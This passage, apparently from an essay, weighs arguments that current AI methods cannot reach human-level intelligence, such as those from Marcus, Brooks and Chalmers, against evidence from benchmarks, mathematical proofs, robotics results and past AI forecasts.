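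Lake and Baroni had suggested another solution in 2017, which was to train a network on many small tasks with similar rules so that it learns how to learn them. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using standard components like those in language models. Errors fell below 1% on the "jump" problem and on similar problems in COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas. This result covers new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

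So neural networks can combine words systematically, at least when the sentence structure is familiar. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they never denied a network might be trained to do this. Their complaint was that nothing about a network guarantees it, whereas a system built on symbols has the ability automatically. That is a serious point about human minds, but AI Impacts' list is about what engineers can build, and engineers don't need the guarantee.

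### Symbolic rules

Marcus's favourite illustration of the difference between a rule and a pattern is a small network he trained in the 1990s to copy numbers. Its training examples were all even numbers written in binary (f(2) = 2, f(4) = 4 and so on). It copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it 15, it output 14.

In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the input unit for the last digit was always off during training. The usual learning procedure adjusts a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit feeding it, so the connections from this unit never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to give 0 every time. "Copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well, and the network had no way to treat x as a variable that could stand for any number.

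A current chatbot shown the same examples will say that f(15) = 15, but it has seen the function f(x) = x countless times, so longer tasks are more revealing. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-3 join the last letters of the words in a list, one word at a time. It got 94% of four-word lists right but only 74% of twelve-word lists. A program following the rule would score 100% on both. The drop is about what we would expect if GPT-3 followed the right rule but made a mistake on 2 or 3% of the letters it added. That's better than Marcus's network, which had the wrong rule, but with a 2% error rate, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about one in 600 million.

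Mathematical proofs need long chains of correct steps, and AI systems now produce them. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable. The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction, so the system can't have copied it from its training data. This system has learned abstract rules, if that means being able to use them correctly on new problems.

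Marcus replies that such systems are no longer pure deep learning. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that a language model that writes and runs code is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. A proof checker is a clear example of symbolic software. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) maintain that large models still struggle to reason reliably with symbols, and that hybrids are the most promising way forward. The letter-joining results give this some support, because a checker can catch errors that would otherwise invalidate a long proof.

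The counter-reply is that the network does the hard part. Lean can reject a bad step but doesn't suggest new constructions, and the network learned how to write the code and when to run it. Human mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody concludes from this that they can't follow rules. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, in a five-page paper. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers. If the checkers only audited the finished proof, the network did the reasoning, but they may also have helped to train it by grading its practice answers.

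The dispute matters less for AI Impacts' list than for Marcus. If the counter-reply is right, deep learning can learn abstract rules and the argument fails. Even if Marcus is right, he has a good case only against deep learning on its own, and the list covers every technique known in 2019. That includes hybrids of deep learning and symbolic systems, which Marcus recommended in the 2018 paper that the list cites for this argument. To defend the argument, a critic would have to claim that connecting the parts of a hybrid, or training a model by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was a qualitatively new idea. These look more like skilful combinations of old ideas, though this is arguable.

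### Hierarchical structure

Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, because it learns correlations between features in a flat list, while language builds larger units out of smaller ones. For example, in "The teenager who crossed the Atlantic set a record", the clause "who crossed the Atlantic" is nested inside the main clause, so the teenager set the record, even though "the Atlantic" comes right before "set a record".

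Small networks do have this weakness. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. The speaker can't tell which "is" to move by counting words from the start of the sentence. The small networks in Bazin and colleagues' comparison failed at this task.

Large models do much better. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) asked several of them to draw the trees linguists use to show which phrases sit inside which. One sentence was "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", which has a clause inside a clause. OpenAI's o1 analysed it correctly and then added another layer of nesting to the sentence. It far outperformed the other models at drawing trees.

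A model that has read linguistics textbooks might be able to describe a structure without being able to use it. Zhou and colleagues' SCAN results are useful here because the model had to act on the structure. It made only 13 errors on the longer sequences, all of them in how the parts fit together. It sometimes read "after" as "and", which puts the actions in the wrong order. In another case it had to repeat a four-part action three times, and it wrote nine actions instead of twelve. The model avoided these nesting mistakes in the thousands of other commands.

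Programs and formal proofs are a harder test because they nest expressions inside one another, often many layers deep. Lean rejects a proof if one bracket closes in the wrong place, so a system that writes long Lean proofs has to keep track of this nesting, whether or not its network has what Marcus would call a natural way to do so.

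## Common sense, long-unsolved tasks and the record of past predictions

Common sense is the last of the six abilities on AI Impacts' list. Readers use it to fill the gaps in ordinary writing, which, unlike a Lean proof, leaves most of its steps unstated.

### Common sense

Marcus and Davis make their case with questions too obvious to ask a person, such as whether a polyester shirt could be used to make a salad, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. They argue that ordinary tasks depend on the same knowledge. For example, someone who reads that a cook pulled a pin out of a carrot and "it had a hole" immediately understands that "it" is the carrot.

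In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks quotes these questions and adds his own challenge, "Read a Book". Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so a machine can't learn much from a book unless it shares that background. Brooks acknowledged that deep learning had picked up some common sense by 2018, but thought the pieces didn't combine into anything as robust as a small child's understanding.

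Brooks also distrusted exams as evidence. In 1961, a program by James Slagle beat MIT students at first-year calculus, but it had no wider competence. Brooks was "supremely confident" that an AI program would need more than fifty years to complete an MIT degree. That forecast now looks wrong for written work, since systems that settle open research problems could surely complete undergraduate problem sets. It is more likely to hold for laboratory classes and for the swimming test he mentions.

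In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would be harder to fake. It uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big." In the first, "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second, to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so a reader has to know that things only fit inside larger things. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the pronouns right, but by 2019 language models were getting about 90%.

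*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Marcus and Davis wrote with three colleagues, accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that they had acquired common sense. One problem was that word associations gave away the answers to some schemas. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program only needs to know that "predators" appears near "lions" more often than near "zebras". In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues created WinoGrande, a much larger set, and filtered out problems with hints like this. The best score by a program dropped to 79%, compared with 94% for people, though GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023.

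SimpleBench is a harder test of everyday reasoning, with 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social cues and trick wording, each with six options, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. In one of the public examples, Beth puts ice cubes in a frying pan while she fries an egg. She adds four in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth, for an average of five a minute. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? She has added 20 by then, but the answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan.

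SimpleBench's website gives a human score of 83.7%, from nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists September scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Each person answered only 25 questions, so the human score, based on 225 answers, has a margin of error of at least five points either way. The best models have caught up with people on this test, but the human sample is too small to show that they are ahead.

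They still get more than one in eight of these questions wrong. *The Unreasonable Benchmark* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) argues that easy, routine tasks often expose weaknesses that very difficult tests miss. Models also make many mistakes about what they see. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard for intuitive reasoning about images and video, the top score is 55.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. Marcus and Davis's argument now looks weak for common sense that people can test in words, but it may still hold for common sense that depends on seeing.

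### Lack of progress

AI Impacts gives two examples of long-unsolved tasks: open-ended question-answering and skilful use of a robot arm.

In his 2018 essay, Jordan complained that enthusiasm for deep learning was distracting researchers from old problems. He wrote that they still needed to bring meaning and reasoning into programs that process language, find good ways to represent causes and uncertainty, and build systems that pursue long-term goals. The question-answering networks that Jia and Liang had tested a year earlier could answer only by highlighting words in a passage.

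Question-answering is now hard to cite as an example of lack of progress, because today's models answer in their own words on almost any subject. The best score on Scale Labs' "Diamond" version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the edge of expert knowledge, is 60.6%, which no single person could match. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads another Scale Labs test, which checks whether an agent notices that it lacks information and asks for it, with a score of 79.7%.

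In January 2018 Brooks predicted a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context without falling into obvious patterns. He thought laboratories might demonstrate one from 2023 onwards, and that people might be using one by 2025. So his pessimism about human-level AI didn't depend on machines being unable to hold a conversation.

Brooks was more worried about hands. When he started programming robot arms at Stanford in 1977, the hand was a pair of parallel fingers that slid together and apart. Forty years later, his own company was selling a hand with the same basic design. Warehouse robots could bring shelves to a worker, but a person still had to pick out the items and pack them, even though companies had strong financial reasons to automate the job. Robots had made even less progress in handling soft, flexible things, such as cloth, meat or the body of a person who needs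 help getting into bed.

Better fingers alone won't make robots dexterous. Brooks points out that a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber, with two fingers and one motion, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. The grabber has no sense of touch at its tips, but its user can still feel weight and resistance through the handle. Brooks's 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that touch is essential, and that companies training robots on videos of people at work are collecting no data about it. Marcus's argument about data hunger applies here too, because nobody has a collection of touch data comparable to the internet's text.

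Some robots have improved a lot since 2018, at least on tasks their makers prepared them for:

- **Warehouse picking.** In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with touch sensors. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item it stocks, at speeds comparable to its workers', and would call a person when it got stuck.
- **Coffee, boxes and laundry.** In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π*0.6 model had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two. Success rates were above 90% on most tasks, after practice and human corrections on each one.
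- **Household chores.** The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which covers 50 chores in a simulator, scored 26%, and that included credit for partly finished chores.

These results are about a year old, but newer assessments are similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with driverless cars a notable exception. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks reviewed his old forecasts and found no solid demonstration of a robot that could repeatedly do even one elder-care task, such as helping someone out of bed. He had predicted that a robot able to do several would not arrive before 2028. He still expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for them by 2040.

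Brooks scores his own predictions, and a "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, so a good score is less impressive than it sounds. But many people in 2018 expected much faster progress than he did, and in robotics he was right. He has even admitted being too optimistic about when a laboratory robot would be able to get around almost any American home, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2026. He now thinks his later dates for selling such a robot may also be too early.

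Most office work doesn't require physical manipulation, but it involves more than answering questions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how much of this work AI agents can complete, using 240 real freelance projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and paid a median of $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

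When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, and Scale Labs now lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects), with GPT-6 Astra one project behind. The top score has risen eightfold in about a year, though the best agent still fails on almost four in five projects.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some of the failures. A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked amateurish. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. Success didn't depend much on how long a job took a person. Agents could finish some programming jobs that would take a person hours in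 minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

AI Impacts' definition also requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project, which is less than the median freelancer's fee. But if a client gave it every project and kept only the acceptable results, each success could cost up to $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, while freelancers earned an average of $633 a project. Clients could lower the cost per success by giving agents only work that agents do well, but they would still have to pay people for the rest.

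Even a perfect score would not meet the definition, because the index leaves out physical work and jobs that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are so self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions.

### Past predictions

AI Impacts' argument from past predictions comes from Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that the pioneers of each new method had tended to make optimistic predictions and disappointment had followed. Many of these predictions weren't obviously unreasonable at the time, so Chalmers thought their failure should change people's expectations significantly, though he wasn't sure exactly how. He recommended that optimism be "leavened with caution".

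The early record of AI predictions is bad. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much caution this justifies. Under the rule, after s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks counts four main approaches to AI: symbolic programs, neural networks, traditional robotics and his own behaviour-based robotics. He says researchers took up neural networks in 1954, 1960 and 1986, and abandoned them each time, before the present revival began in 2006. If each of these earlier waves counts separately, there have been six failures, and the chance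 for current methods is 1/8, or about 13%. If the three waves count as one, there have been four failures, and the chance is 1/6, or about 17%.

Neither number is very reliable, because the rule treats all attempts as alike, even though today's systems have vastly more data and computing power than those of 1960. But both are well above zero. A method can also succeed after an earlier failure. Today's neural networks still learn by backpropagation, the error-correcting procedure that revived the field in 1986, so the disappointment that followed didn't mean the method was wrong.

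Forecasters have since made the opposite mistake. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the source of AI Impacts' definition, asked AI researchers when machines would reach particular milestones. The table gives the year by which the median researcher expected a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots were still slower in late 2025 |
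| Write simple algorithms in good Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get high marks | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025; the best human scored 90 |

The researchers underestimated progress on written work, by 25 years for the Putnam, and overestimated progress on laundry. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

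In the first survey, in 2016, AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. By the 2023 survey, that date had moved to 2047. But when Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents about the automation of all occupations, their answer was 2116, so the inconsistency that led Bergal to discount such surveys remains.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a panel report published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is limited evidence for AI Impacts' list, because a researcher who doubts that scaling is enough could still expect success from a new combination of known techniques, which might count as "current methods". The respondents also answered before most of the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026.

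### Other fields

Brooks's last argument is that some problems take a long time to solve. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later, using a method Rainer Weiss had sketched in 1967. For more than sixty years, people had been predicting that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop, despite the financial incentive to turn lead into gold. Brooks suspected that human-level AI was harder than any of these, so he estimated that it would take hundreds of years.

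His other example was P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It had been open for 47 years when Brooks wrote, and he noted that it requires no engineering, "Just thinking." *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and says not to expect AI to settle it soon.

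The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, previously held that title. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the announcement of a formally verified proof, found with AI, to 20 November. In 2018 Brooks could have added the hypothesis to his list as a problem that had resisted mathematicians for 159 years, but the proof was announced only eight years later. The time a problem has gone unsolved is weak evidence of how much longer it will remain so.

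Other comparisons are also easy to find. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Enrico Fermi's team ran a nuclear reactor nine years later. A forecast based on fission will therefore give a much shorter wait than one based on fusion. Even Brooks's examples don't clearly imply a wait of centuries. If AI research began in 1956 and takes as long as detecting gravitational waves did, human-level AI will arrive in 2055.

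Brooks could reply that he used these cases to show that clear theories, available technology and a large financial reward don't guarantee quick success, not to calculate a date. Anyone who expects human-level AI soon would then have to explain how researchers will solve the specific problems that remain. He listed seven of these problems, including manipulation and reading. He admitted that his list might soon look wrong, but expected that whatever made it outdated would be something most researchers didn't yet know about.

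That was a good guess. Brooks's *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, an index of his essays, dates the series to 15 July 2018. OpenAI had released the first GPT a month earlier, to little attention, and later GPT models provided most of the evidence against his section on reading.

The comparison with other fields works better for robots. Physicists had to build and improve detectors before they could find gravitational waves, and robot makers likewise have to build hands, wear them out and collect touch data that doesn't yet exist. This could easily take decades. It is less clear why it should take centuries, since Brooks himself hopes for dexterous hands by 2040.
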